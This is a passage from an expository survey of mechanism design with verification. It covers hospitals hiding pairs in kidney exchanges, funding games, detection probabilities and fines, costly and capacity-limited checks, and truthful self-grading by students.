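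Their main example goes back to Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver. There are seven pairs, and each can swap only with its neighbours in the list:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | first | second | second | first | first | first | second |

At most six patients can get a kidney, because seven is an odd number. Any mechanism that maximizes transplants therefore leaves out a patient from one of the hospitals, and that hospital can gain by hiding two pairs:

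- If the first hospital hides pairs 5 and 6, the only way to carry out two swaps among the remaining pairs is to match 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The hospital then matches 5 with 6 itself, and all four of its patients get a kidney.
- If the second hospital hides pairs 2 and 3, the only way to carry out two swaps is to match 4 with 5 and 6 with 7. The hospital then matches 2 with 3 itself, and all three of its patients get a kidney.

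If only one hospital hides its pairs, six patients still get a kidney. When the first hospital hides its pairs, the second hospital's pair 7 is left unmatched, and when the second hospital hides its pairs, the first hospital's pair 1 is left unmatched. If both hide their pairs, only pairs 1, 4 and 7 remain in the exchange. None of them can swap with each other, so only four patients get a kidney.

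### How many transplants truthfulness costs

The example also shows that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee more than half the maximum number of transplants. Suppose such a mechanism leaves out one of the first hospital's patients when all seven pairs take part. If the hospital hides pairs 5 and 6, two swaps are still possible, but the mechanism can carry out at most one, because the hospital would gain by hiding the pairs if both went ahead. The same argument applies if the mechanism leaves out one of the second hospital's patients.

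A lottery can do better, but no randomised truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 7/8 of the maximum. On average, at most six of the seven patients get a kidney, so either the first hospital expects at most 3.5 transplants or the second at most 2.5. In the first case, the hospital can hide pairs 5 and 6 and be sure of two transplants, so a truthful exchange may give it at most 1.5 more on average. The exchange can then carry out both remaining swaps with a probability of at most 3/4, and otherwise at most one, for an average of at most 7/4 swaps when the maximum is 2. An earlier version of the paper gave the 7/8 limit as 3/4, which Ashlagi and colleagues corrected.

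For two hospitals, a deterministic mechanism guarantees at least half the maximum number of transplants. It chooses the largest set of swaps that gives each hospital as many internal swaps as it could arrange alone. In the example, it matches 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, which leaves out pair 1. If the first hospital hides pairs 5 and 6, the mechanism matches only 2 with 3, because that swap is internal to the second hospital. The first hospital then has two transplants instead of three.

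With three hospitals, this mechanism is no longer truthful. Suppose ten pairs stand in a line. The first hospital owns pairs 3 and 8, the second owns 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10, and the third owns 2 and 9. If everybody is truthful and ties go to the first hospital, the mechanism matches 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 7 and 8 with 9, so the second hospital gets four transplants. If the second hospital hides pairs 5 and 6, it no longer has any internal swaps for the mechanism to protect. The mechanism then matches 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 7 with 8 and 9 with 10, and the hospital matches 5 with 6 itself, so all six of its patients get a kidney.

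### The Mix and Match mechanism

Ashlagi and colleagues solve this by dividing the hospitals into two groups. Their mechanism still protects each hospital's internal swaps, but it allows swaps between two hospitals only if those hospitals are in different groups. In the ten-pair example, at least two of the three hospitals are in the same group, so the mechanism can't combine the swaps that made hiding profitable.

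One proves that the mechanism is truthful by comparing the swaps made when a hospital reports all its pairs with the swaps made when it hides some, including any swaps the hospital arranges itself. Together, the two sets form chains in which swaps from one set alternate with swaps from the other.

Every other hospital has the maximum number of internal swaps in both sets, so if a chain enters such a hospital through a swap from one set and leaves again, it must leave through a swap from the other set. Swaps between hospitals also always cross from one group to the other. Together, these facts mean that a chain that leaves the lying hospital through a swap gained by lying can return only through a swap lost by lying. The gains and losses cancel, except for at most two gains at the ends of the chain. If the hospital loses an internal swap by lying, the two transplants lost there offset these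 remaining gains. Otherwise, the hospital could gain only if the mechanism had failed to choose the largest permitted set of swaps or had broken a tie wrongly.

A fixed division of the hospitals gives no guarantee about the number of transplants, because the only possible swap might be between two hospitals in the same group. *Mix and Match* therefore assigns each hospital to a group by coin toss. The mechanism is universally truthful, since hospitals have no reason to hide pairs even if they know the groups.

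On average, the mechanism carries out at least half the maximum number of swaps. Protecting an internal swap may require giving up two swaps between hospitals, but the mechanism would have allowed each of those only half the time. For example, if four pairs are in a line, each pair can swap only with its neighbors, and the middle two are at one hospital and the outer two at another, then two swaps are possible at once. The mechanism always carries out only the swap between the middle two.

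*An Improved 2-Agent Kidney Exchange Mechanism* (Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and Procaccia, 2011) raised the guarantee for two hospitals to two thirds. The mechanism gives each internal swap a weight of 1 and each swap between hospitals a weight of 1/2, and considers only the sets of swaps with the greatest total weight. It then tosses a coin to choose either the largest or the smallest of these sets. In the four-pair example, the middle swap and the two outer swaps each have a total weight of 1, so the mechanism carries out 1.5 swaps on average. Hospitals cannot gain on average by hiding pairs, although they might if they knew how the coin would land.

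A gap remains between two thirds and the upper limit of 7/8. For three or more hospitals, less is known about deterministic mechanisms, which don't use chance. In the first version of *Mix and Match*, Ashlagi, Kash and colleagues (2010) conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum.

### Whether truthfulness saves transplants

The worst case may be rare, so Ashlagi and colleagues also simulated exchanges with realistic blood types and tissue compatibility. They compared their mechanism with the best possible result and with what happens if each hospital first matches its own pairs and reveals only the rest. The table shows the average number of patients who got a kidney in some of these simulations:

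| Hospitals | Pairs at each | Best possible | Mix and Match | Hospitals match their own pairs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 91.4 | 89.0 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 150 | 312.5 | 283.3 | 283.7 |
| 10 | 30 | 146.1 | 124.9 | 133.6 |
| 30 | 15 | 229.2 | 197.7 | 212.1 |

The mechanism does far better than its guarantee of one half. But in every simulation with four or more hospitals, it produced fewer transplants than an exchange in which all the hospitals hid pairs. With 30 hospitals, ruling out swaps within each group lost about 14% of the possible transplants, while the hiding it was meant to prevent lost about 7%. Ashlagi and colleagues conceded in the 2010 version that it may also be hard to persuade hospitals that they serve their patients best by refusing to match them with those of half the other hospitals.

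These results support the less demanding approach of Ashlagi and Roth, who require only that hospitals expect to gain little by hiding pairs, given what they know about the population. They first ask how many transplants are lost by making participation individually rational, meaning that no hospital gets fewer transplants than it could arrange alone.

Individual rationality can greatly reduce the number of transplants when exchanges can include more than two pairs. Suppose a hospital has two pairs that can swap with each other, and one of them could instead join a three-way exchange with two pairs from another hospital. The three-way exchange produces three transplants, but the first hospital gets only one of them, instead of two from the swap. Individual rationality therefore requires the swap, and one fewer transplant takes place. In the worst case, if up to k pairs can take part in an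 exchange and k is at least 3, individual rationality reduces the number of transplants to 1/(k − 1) of the maximum.

On average, requiring individual rationality reduces the number of transplants only slightly. In simulations with three-way exchanges and about ten pairs at each hospital, the number fell from 7.07 to 6.91 with two hospitals and from 88.81 to 88.08 with sixteen. Ashlagi and Roth also prove that in large exchanges with hospitals of moderate size, the loss is only about 1%.

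Individual rationality alone doesn't stop hospitals from hiding pairs. In the seven-pair example, the first hospital could arrange only two transplants alone and gets at least three from the exchange if it enrols all its pairs, but it can still gain by hiding some. Ashlagi and Roth propose a bonus mechanism, which they compare to frequent-flyer programmes. It gives hospitals that enrol their easy-to-match pairs a better chance of a match for their hard-to-match ones. They prove that in large exchanges, enrolling every pair is approximately an equilibrium under this mechanism, and almost no transplants are lost.

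The bonus matters because easy pairs are especially useful to others. For example, a patient with blood type A may have a donor with type O whose tissue doesn't match. The donor's kidney could go to a patient with type O, who can't accept any other type and whose own donor may have type A. If the hospital instead matches this pair with another of its pairs, in which the patient and donor both have type A, the two pairs produce two transplants when they could have helped to produce four.

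### What exchange programmes have done

Around the time of *Mix and Match*, exchanges gave some extra priority to swaps within a hospital, mainly to reduce travel. Ashlagi and Roth point out that this didn't guarantee hospitals the swaps they could arrange alone or ensure that the exchange used their pairs efficiently. They also warn that incentives weren't the only reason hospitals withheld pairs. Some didn't collect all the medical data that the programmes required, and some struggled to recover the cost of testing donors whose kidneys went to other hospitals.

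One reviewer of Ashlagi and Roth's article suggested a law requiring hospitals to enrol every pair. Ashlagi and Roth reply that such laws are hard to pass because hospitals need discretion in treating individual patients.

The same conflict arises between countries that pool their patients. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) treats it as a cooperative game in which each country or hospital wants as many transplants as possible for its own patients. It also describes an alternative from other researchers, a *rejection-proof* mechanism, under which no participant gains by refusing the proposed exchanges if the others accept them. Such a mechanism addresses hospitals that back out after seeing the result, but not those that never enrol their pairs.

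### Patients who hide a second donor

Patients can hide donors too. If a patient lists several donors but the exchange uses at most one, listing more can only help. *Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors* (Caragiannis, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) studies exchanges that may use two. When a patient receives a kidney, one of the patient's donors completes the swap and the other can give to somebody else. In simulations of two-way swaps where a fifth of patients had two donors, this raised the share of patients who got a kidney from slightly over 50% to 58–60%.

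A patient who needs to offer only one donor may prefer to spare the other an operation. Suppose two patients each have two donors. They can swap first donors, with each giving a kidney to the other patient, and each second donor can give to one further patient, so the maximum is four transplants. Any mechanism that guarantees more than half the maximum must carry out at least three, so it uses both donors of at least one of the two patients. If that patient hides the second donor, three transplants are still possible, and the mechanism must carry out at least two. That requires the original swap, so the patient still gets a kidney and the second donor avoids an operation.

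So no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee more than half. A mechanism that uses at most one donor per patient reaches this limit, but it loses the whole benefit of second donors.

Caragiannis and colleagues also propose a lottery. With a small probability, the exchange carries out no transplants, and this probability rises slightly with each missing donor. Hiding a donor then always reduces the patient's chance of a kidney, while the expected number of transplants can be as close to the maximum as desired. But the closer it gets, the smaller the penalty for hiding. A patient who wants to spare a relative an operation might accept a tiny reduction in the chance of a kidney, so the lottery deters hiding only if patients care about nothing except getting a kidney.

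### Funding Games

Applicants for grants can also mislead a funder without saying anything false. In *Funding Games*, Bar-Noy, Gai and colleagues (2011) consider a funder with m identical items to distribute, such as units of money or computing time. Each applicant requests a number of items and states how much it would achieve with them. The funder can check that this claim isn't exaggerated, as in the licence auctions, but not whether the applicant could achieve more. It also doesn't learn what the applicant could achieve with fewer items. Each extra item is worth no more to an applicant than the one before, so a much smaller grant might achieve nearly as much.

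Applicants have a reason to hide that they could manage with fewer items. Suppose the funder treats the requests as fixed and chooses the combination with the highest total value. There are 100 applicants and 100 items, and each applicant would achieve a value slightly above 1 with a single item and hardly any more with all 100. If every applicant requests everything, the funder can satisfy only one, for a total slightly above 1. No applicant can do better by changing only its own request if ties are broken against it, but giving each applicant one item would have produced a total of more than 100. With more applicants and items, the loss grows without limit.

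Bar-Noy and colleagues propose ranking requests by stated value per item. The funder fills them in that order until the items run out, so the last successful applicant may get only part of its request. This discourages excessive requests. An applicant that would achieve a value of 10 with one item and 12 with two is ranked at 10 per item if it asks for one but only 6 if it asks for two, so asking for two may leave it with nothing.

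The rule doesn't make applicants reveal everything, and asking for the right amount isn't a dominant strategy. Bar-Noy and colleagues measure the loss in a Nash equilibrium and prove that the best possible total is at most twice the total in any equilibrium, even if applicants know only the probabilities of the others' values.

The following example comes close to this limit. Of 300 items, the first applicant would achieve 300 with one or more, and the second would achieve 1 per item. If both request everything, their ratios are equal. If ties go to the first applicant, it gets all the items, and the total is 300. Giving it one item and the second applicant 299 would have produced a total of 599.

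Splitting the funding into rounds reduces the loss. Suppose the funder distributes 100 items first and 200 later. The first applicant may take all 100 in the first round, but it then has no use for more, so the second applicant gets the other 200. The total is now 500. With k rounds of sizes in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k, the best possible total is at most 1 + 1/k times what the applicants achieve. No other sizes give a better bound in this analysis. The result assumes that applicants treat each round as the last, which is why the funder doesn't tell them how many rounds or items there will be.

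### Why payments do not solve the problem

When agents can only hide goods, payments can make every allocation rule truthful, because lies never form a cycle. This still holds if hidden goods keep their value, as long as the payments cover what agents could gain from using those goods privately. The difficulty is finding someone to make the payments and something to pay with.

In the household example, money would be enough. If the second household bought the chairs for 3 each and the first bought the lamp for 3.50, each good would go to the household that values it most. The first household would end with 6.50 and the second with 10.50, compared with 4 and 8 without trade. Hiding a chair would leave the first household worse off by 1, because it would keep something worth 2 instead of selling it for 3. Without money, a household can be compensated only with one of the other's goods, and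 a chair or a lamp may be worth too much or too little.

An exchange economy has no organiser with money of its own. Any payment has to come from the traders' goods, so the payments must balance, and the result about hiding doesn't guarantee that they do. If money is one of those goods, traders can hide that too. The funder in *Funding Games* is in a similar position if it distributes money, because every payment for a fuller application would leave less for grants.

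If a kidney exchange left out one of the first hospital's patients in the seven-pair example, it would have to give the hospital a payment it valued as much as that patient's transplant. But most countries ban payments for organs.

A promise of future transplants can sometimes replace money. In *Strategy-Proof and Efficient Kidney Exchange Using a Credit Mechanism*, Hajaj, Dickerson and colleagues study exchanges that run repeatedly and keep a credit balance for each transplant centre. Their mechanism is truthful and maximizes the number of transplants, which is impossible in a single round. However, it is individually rational only in the long run, so a centre may have to accept fewer transplants now than it could have arranged alone.

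## Checks that sometimes miss a lie or are too costly to make on everyone

In most of the results so far, a check either always stops a given lie or never does. But an inspector who visits one farm in ten finds a hidden cow only some of the time, and an organiser may want to visit as few farms as possible because visits cost money. An agent then has to weigh the gain from a lie against the risk of being caught.

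### The risk of detection

Caragiannis and colleagues replace the set of permitted reports M(t) with a probability for each pair of types. Let d be the probability that a check exposes an agent of true type t that reports t′. The check never accuses a truthful agent. If an exposed agent keeps its outcome but loses its payment and pays a fine F, truth is a best response when

t(f(t)) + p(t) ≥ t(f(t′)) + (1 − d) · p(t′) − d · F for every t′

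If an exposed agent loses the good as well as the payment, and there is no fine, the condition becomes

t(f(t)) + p(t) ≥ (1 − d) · [t(f(t′)) + p(t′)]

Both conditions hold the other agents' reports fixed, and d does not depend on those reports. Telling the truth is therefore a dominant strategy for agents who maximize their expected utility.

In the earlier aid example, the agency wants to give aid only to people without goods, who value it at 3, while owners of one good value it at 5. Suppose the agency cannot detect hidden goods, but exposes a false claim of ownership with probability d and then withholds the payment. It needs two conditions:

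- An owner does not gain by hiding the good: p₁ ≥ 5 + p₀.
- A person without goods does not gain by claiming one: 3 + p₀ ≥ (1 − d) · p₁.

Setting p₁ to its minimum, 5 + p₀, turns the second condition into p₀ ≥ 2/d − 5.

| Probability of detection | Smallest payment to a person without goods | Smallest payment to an owner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3 | 2 |
| 40% | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 15 | 20 |
| 1% | 195 | 200 |

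Even a 1% risk of detection deters a lie if the agent has enough to lose. But with a 10% detection rate and nine owners for each person without goods, the agency would have to spend 195 to deliver aid that the recipient values at 3. A fine of 15 would bring the payments back to 0 for the person without goods and 5 for each owner. A person who falsely claimed a good would then receive 5 with probability 0.9 and pay 15 with probability 0.1, for an average of 3, which equals the value of the aid.

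Taking back the aid is a weaker deterrent. Suppose the agency pays nobody but can sometimes detect hidden goods. An honest owner gets nothing, so hiding the good is worth trying unless detection is certain.

### Which rules become truthful

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that payments can make an allocation rule truthful exactly when no cycle of undetectable lies has a positive total gain. This is Rochet's cycle condition applied only to lies with no risk of detection. If every lie carries some risk, payments can make every rule truthful.

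The proof starts with payments that deter the undetectable lies and adds the same large amount to every payment. This does not change the incentives for undetectable lies, but anyone who tells another lie now risks losing the large amount. Fines do not enlarge the set of rules that can be made truthful, because higher payments have the same effect.

The theorem assumes that values are bounded and that detection probabilities are either zero or above some fixed minimum. The second assumption can fail when small lies are hard to detect. Suppose a machine's owner declares that a job will take 60 minutes, and the organiser checks once, at a random time between 50 and 70 minutes. If the job really takes 64 minutes, the organiser exposes the lie with probability 4/20, or 20%. If it takes 60.1 minutes, the probability is 0.5%. With finitely many possible speeds, the nonzero detection probabilities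 still have a minimum, but with a continuous range they can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite addition to the payments is sure to be large enough.

If small lies carry no risk at all, the earlier negative results about checks that catch only large lies apply.

With n types, an algorithm can find the smallest payments for a truthful mechanism quickly, in roughly n⁴ log n steps. Minimising the cost of an untruthful mechanism is NP-hard, even if the organiser already knows which outcome to attach to each report. Caragiannis and colleagues found a fast method for a special case in which every outcome is a burden, the types are arranged in a line, and each type can pretend to be only the next one.

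*Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) shows that if fines are large and values are bounded, an organiser can implement any allocation rule while checking only a constant number of agents on average, however many there are. Telling the truth is then *obviously* dominant, which is stronger than ordinary dominance. The worst an agent can expect from telling the truth is at least as good as the best it can expect from lying.

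### Choosing a test

The chance of detecting a lie may depend on the organiser's choices. In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, an agent reports a type and the organiser then picks a test. Each type has its own probability of passing each test, and an agent can always fail on purpose. Unlike in the previous model, honest agents may fail too.

For example, suppose an employer wants to check whether applicants are fluent in a language and has three tests:

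| Test | Fluent applicants who pass | Other applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 0% |

Test A can replace test B. If the employer counts a random two thirds of the passes on A, fluent applicants pass 60% of the time, as on B, but the others pass 20% of the time instead of 30%.

Neither test C nor test A can replace the other. To let 90% of fluent applicants through using C, the employer would have to pass 80% of the applicants who fail it, which would also let through 80% of applicants who aren't fluent. Using A, the employer would have to fail everyone to keep out all the applicants who aren't fluent.

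In general, let a and b be the probabilities that the claimed type passes tests A and B, and a′ and b′ the probabilities for some other type. Test A is *more discerning* for the claimed type if, for every other type,

a/a′ ≥ b/b′ when a ≥ b

(1 − a′)/(1 − a) ≥ (1 − b′)/(1 − b) when a < b

The first line covers cases like the one above, where the organiser discards some passes. The second covers cases where it forgives some failures.

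Ball and Kattwinkel call a test *most discerning* for a type if it is more discerning for that type than every other test. They prove that if every type has such a test, the organiser loses nothing by always giving agents the test for the type they claim. The tests then reduce to one number for each pair of types, the probability that one type can pass the other's test. If the organiser uses a test that isn't most discerning, then under some preferences it gives up an achievable result.

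These results concern a single agent, so beliefs about other agents don't matter. Telling the truth maximises the agent's expected utility over the test results. Ball and Kattwinkel find that, as tests improve, the profit-maximising solution for a seller moves continuously from the one without verification to one that leaves the buyer no surplus.

### One good and a price for each check

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers an organiser who has one good to give away and cannot pay or charge the agents. Every agent wants the good. An agent's type t is what the organiser would gain by giving it the good, and the organiser can learn t with certainty at a cost c. For example, the dean with a job slot to assign might incur this cost to investigate how well a department would use the slot, instead of relying on the evidence that departments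 present.

The best mechanism picks one *favoured agent* in advance and sets a threshold for t − c, the value of giving the good to an agent after paying for the check:

1. If every other agent reports a value of t − c below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the good and the organiser checks nobody.
2. Otherwise, the organiser checks the agent with the highest reported t − c, which may be the favoured one. That agent gets the good if its report was true.

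Suppose there are two departments, each with a value spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a check costs 8. The threshold comes from a number t* that solves

E[t] = E[max(t, t*)] − c

where E is the average over the favoured agent's possible types. Here t* is 40, since both sides then equal 50. The threshold is t* − c = 32, so the dean gives the slot to the favoured department unless the other one claims a value above 40. If the other claims exactly 40, the dean is indifferent between giving the slot to the favoured department unchecked and checking the better of the two.

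| Rule | Average value to the dean after checking costs |
|---|---|
| Always give the slot to the same department | 50 |
| Always check the higher claim | 58.7 |
| Favoured department with the best threshold | 60.8 |
| Give it to the better department, if the dean knew the values | 66.7 |

To see why no other mechanism does better, let P(t) be the probability that a department reporting t gets the slot, and Q(t) the probability that it gets the slot after a check. A liar succeeds only if the dean doesn't check, so a false report of t succeeds with probability P(t) − Q(t), whatever the liar's true type. Let φ be the lowest probability of getting the slot that any type of this department has if it is truthful. Truth is then a best response for every type if

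P(t) − Q(t) ≤ φ for every t

Checks cost money, so the dean makes as few as this condition allows and sets Q(t) = P(t) − φ. The department's average contribution to the dean's result is then

E[P(t) · (t − c)] + φ · c

A higher guaranteed chance φ reduces the number of checks, but the dean must then give the slot to weak candidates more often. For given values of φ, the dean does best with a threshold. Above it, the department with the highest t − c wins, and below it, each department gets only its guaranteed chance. Once the threshold is fixed, the dean's result is linear in the guarantees, so some optimal solution gives the whole guarantee to one department. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal mechanism is essentially a random choice among favoured-agent mechanisms.

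Telling the truth is a dominant strategy in the sense used here. The favoured agent's report matters only if somebody else exceeds the threshold, and in that case nobody can win with a false report. The proof shows that the mechanism is optimal even among those where truth is best only on average over the others' types, so the organiser loses nothing by insisting on a dominant strategy.

The favoured agent is the one with the highest t* − c. Agents who are expensive to check, have better prospects or are more predictable are more likely to be favoured. The rule therefore gives departments a reason to make themselves harder to investigate. Being favoured always helps an agent, but sometimes not by much. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, the favoured agent gets the good only just over 1% of the time.

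Fines reduce the number of checks needed. If all agents value the good equally and a fine hurts an agent F times as much as the good benefits it, the organiser needs to make each check with a probability of only 1/(1 + F). A liar then expects to lose as much from fines as it gains from the good. If checks are slightly inaccurate, a mechanism close to this one is still nearly optimal, but Ben-Porath and colleagues leave open what is optimal when errors are larger.

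*Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (2026) finds a similar rule for agents waiting in a queue. The organiser gives the good to the agent with the highest claim and checks only when it allocates.

### More goods than checks

An immigration office may be limited by the size of its review team rather than by the price of each review. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, study an organiser who has several identical goods and can make free checks, but fewer checks than there are goods. Their motivating example is a government that gives work permits to skilled immigrants.

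Suppose there are three applicants, two permits and one check, and each applicant's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The office could check the highest claim, give that applicant a permit and raffle the other permit between the remaining two. The average total value is then 1.125, compared with 1 for a pure lottery. But this rule deters lying more than it needs to, because an applicant who falsely makes the highest claim is certain to get no permit, when honesty would have given them at least an even chance of one. The office can therefore award permits more on merit and accept some risk of missing a lie.

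The best rule in this example has two cutoffs, at about 0.35 and 0.45. An applicant wins a permit on merit with a claim above 0.45 that is among the top two, or a claim between 0.35 and 0.45 that is the highest. The office checks one of these winners at random and distributes any remaining permits by lottery. The lottery gives even the weakest applicants about a 35% chance of a permit, which is just enough to deter them from lying. The average total is 1.223, close to the 1.25 the office could reach if it knew every applicant's value.

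Here, telling the truth is best only in expectation, given what an applicant believes about the others. An applicant with a low value who knew that both rivals had values above 0.45 would gain nothing by telling the truth, while a false claim to be the best would escape the check half the time. Erlanson and Kleiner prove that no version of the optimal rule avoids this problem.

The problem disappears if applicants arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer, as in *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026). An applicant's result then depends only on its own report and on how many goods and checks are left, so telling the truth is best whatever the others report.

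Taori proves that as long as goods outnumber checks, the organiser can do equally well by accepting the next applicant unchecked or by checking only claims above a threshold. In the example with three applicants, if the office accepts the first one unchecked, it gets 0.5 on average and has one permit and one check left for the other two. Its best option is then to check the second applicant if the claim is above 0.5 and otherwise accept the third, which adds 0.625 on average. If the office instead checks the first applicant when the claim is above 0.5, half the time it gets an average of 0.75 from that applicant and 0.5 from another accepted unchecked. The other half of the time, it accepts both remaining applicants, for an average total of 1. Both approaches average 1.125 in total. Once there are as many checks as goods, using the threshold is strictly better.

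### Checking only the agents who affect the result

Some decisions depend on very few of the reports. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2015) gives the example of placing a facility on a street to minimize the longest distance anyone has to travel. The best place is halfway between the two outermost homes.

If homes are at 0, 4 and 10, the facility belongs at 5, halfway between the outermost homes. Without checks, the resident at 0 could claim to live at −10 and bring the facility to 0. The organiser can prevent this by verifying only the two outermost reported addresses. If it finds a lie, it ignores that report and starts again with the others. Here the facility would go to 7, which is worse for the liar than 5. Telling the truth is therefore a dominant strategy, and the organiser can stop checking once it has confirmed two outermost addresses,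 however many people live on the street.

Fotakis and colleagues extend this to any choice among m outcomes, where each agent has a value for each outcome and the organiser wants to maximise the total. Their *Power mechanism* works as follows:

1. It chooses an outcome with probability proportional to the outcome's total declared value raised to the power ℓ.
2. It draws ℓ agents to check, with repetition, and each draw picks an agent with probability proportional to that agent's declared value for the chosen outcome.
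3. If all of them were truthful, the outcome stands. Otherwise, the mechanism discards the false reports and starts again.

With two outcomes worth 60 and 40, the mechanism chooses the better one with a probability of 69% if ℓ is 2 and 88% if ℓ is 5. An agent that exaggerates its value for an outcome makes that outcome more likely, but it also becomes more likely to face a check if the mechanism chooses that outcome. These two effects cancel exactly, so only truthful reports influence the final probabilities.

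If ℓ = ln m/ε, the mechanism achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible total on average. For 100 outcomes and ε = 0.1, it has to check at most about 46 truthful agents, whether there are a thousand or a million. Truth is only approximately a dominant strategy, since it guarantees at least a fraction 1 − ε of the expected value of any lie. Two variants make it exactly dominant for agents who care about expected value, each at some cost:

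| Mechanism | Truth | Result | Agents checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | nearly dominant | at least 1 − ε of the best total | at most ln m/ε |
| Partial Power | dominant | at least 1 − ε of the best total, but sometimes chooses nothing | order ln m/ε² |
| Exponential | dominant | at most εn below the best total, for n agents | ln m/ε on average |

Without checks, no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 1/m of the best total, even with a lottery. Fotakis and colleagues also prove that a truthful mechanism must check at least on the order of log m agents on average to guarantee any fixed fraction of that total. This is because a lukewarm supporter could gain by pretending to be enthusiastic if one more enthusiastic supporter would raise an outcome's probability. The mechanism must therefore check each enthusiastic supporter with a probability at least as large as that increase.

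### Students who grade themselves

In the allocation problems above, agents compete for a limited number of goods. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies a case without competition. Students take an exam at home and report their own scores, and the teacher can call in some of them to retake it under supervision. Every student wants the highest possible grade.

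The teacher must make honest reporting a dominant strategy and cannot give a grade below −ξ. An honest student must never get less than they deserve, whatever the others report. Within these limits, the teacher wants to check few students and keep grades close to true competence.

The mechanism uses a cutoff γ. Anybody who reports γ or less gets γ without a check. A student who reports a higher score r faces a check with probability

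q = (r − γ)/(r + ξ)

and gets r unless the check exposes a lie, in which case the grade is −ξ. A liar can therefore expect

(1 − q) · r − q · ξ = γ

whichever score above γ they claim. An honest student gets at least γ, so nobody gains by lying. With a cutoff of 60 and a lowest grade of 0, the teacher checks a quarter of the students who report 80. If the lowest grade is −100, checking 11% of them is enough.

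Meir and colleagues prove that no other mechanism within these limits does better on both goals. Let γ be the highest grade a liar can expect in any such mechanism. Every honest student must then get at least γ, so weak students' grades are at least as inflated as under the cutoff rule. The teacher must also check each higher score with probability at least q, or liars could expect more than γ. The cutoff is a guarantee like φ in the dean's problem. In both cases, the organiser needs fewer checks when the weakest agents get more for telling the truth.

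If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the lowest grade is 0, a cutoff of 30 inflates grades by 4.5 points on average and requires checks on 34% of students. Real scores are often less spread out. Meir and colleagues find that for scores distributed like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test, checking 20% of students keeps average inflation below 5% of the grade. If the lowest grade is 0 and some students deserve it, grading everybody accurately would require checking every student who reports more than 0.

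A teacher who doesn't know the distribution in advance can calculate a separate cutoff for each student from the other students' reports. Telling the truth remains a dominant strategy, because students cannot influence their own cutoffs. With n students and grades between 0 and 1, the average inflation exceeds the teacher's target by at most 1/n, and the teacher needs no more checks than if they knew the distribution.

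These results assume that a retake reveals competence exactly. In reality, an honest student may have a bad day. Meir and colleagues therefore relax the requirement, so that honest students get at least what they deserve on average. In their simplest mechanism for this case, with scores between 0 and 1, a student who reports r faces a check with probability r. Without a check, the grade is r + 1/4. After a check with result s, it is 2s − 3/4. If the student's true average is t, the expected grade is

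1/4 + t² − (r − t)²

This is highest when r = t, so telling the truth is a dominant strategy for students who care about their expected grade. But if competence is spread evenly, the teacher has to check half the students, and grades are still too high by 1/12 on average. Other versions reduce the inflation but need more checks or harsher penalties. Meir and colleagues conjecture that if grades cannot be negative, no mechanism with noisy checks beats a random choice between checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

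If the teacher knows exactly how many students deserve each grade, though not which ones, nearly all checks can be avoided. When more students claim some grades than deserve them, the teacher checks everyone who claimed the highest of those grades. The only Nash equilibrium is for all students to tell the truth. Nobody is then checked, and grades are almost exact, even if checks are noisy. Truth-telling is no longer a dominant strategy, though, because a student's risk of being checked depends on what the others report.
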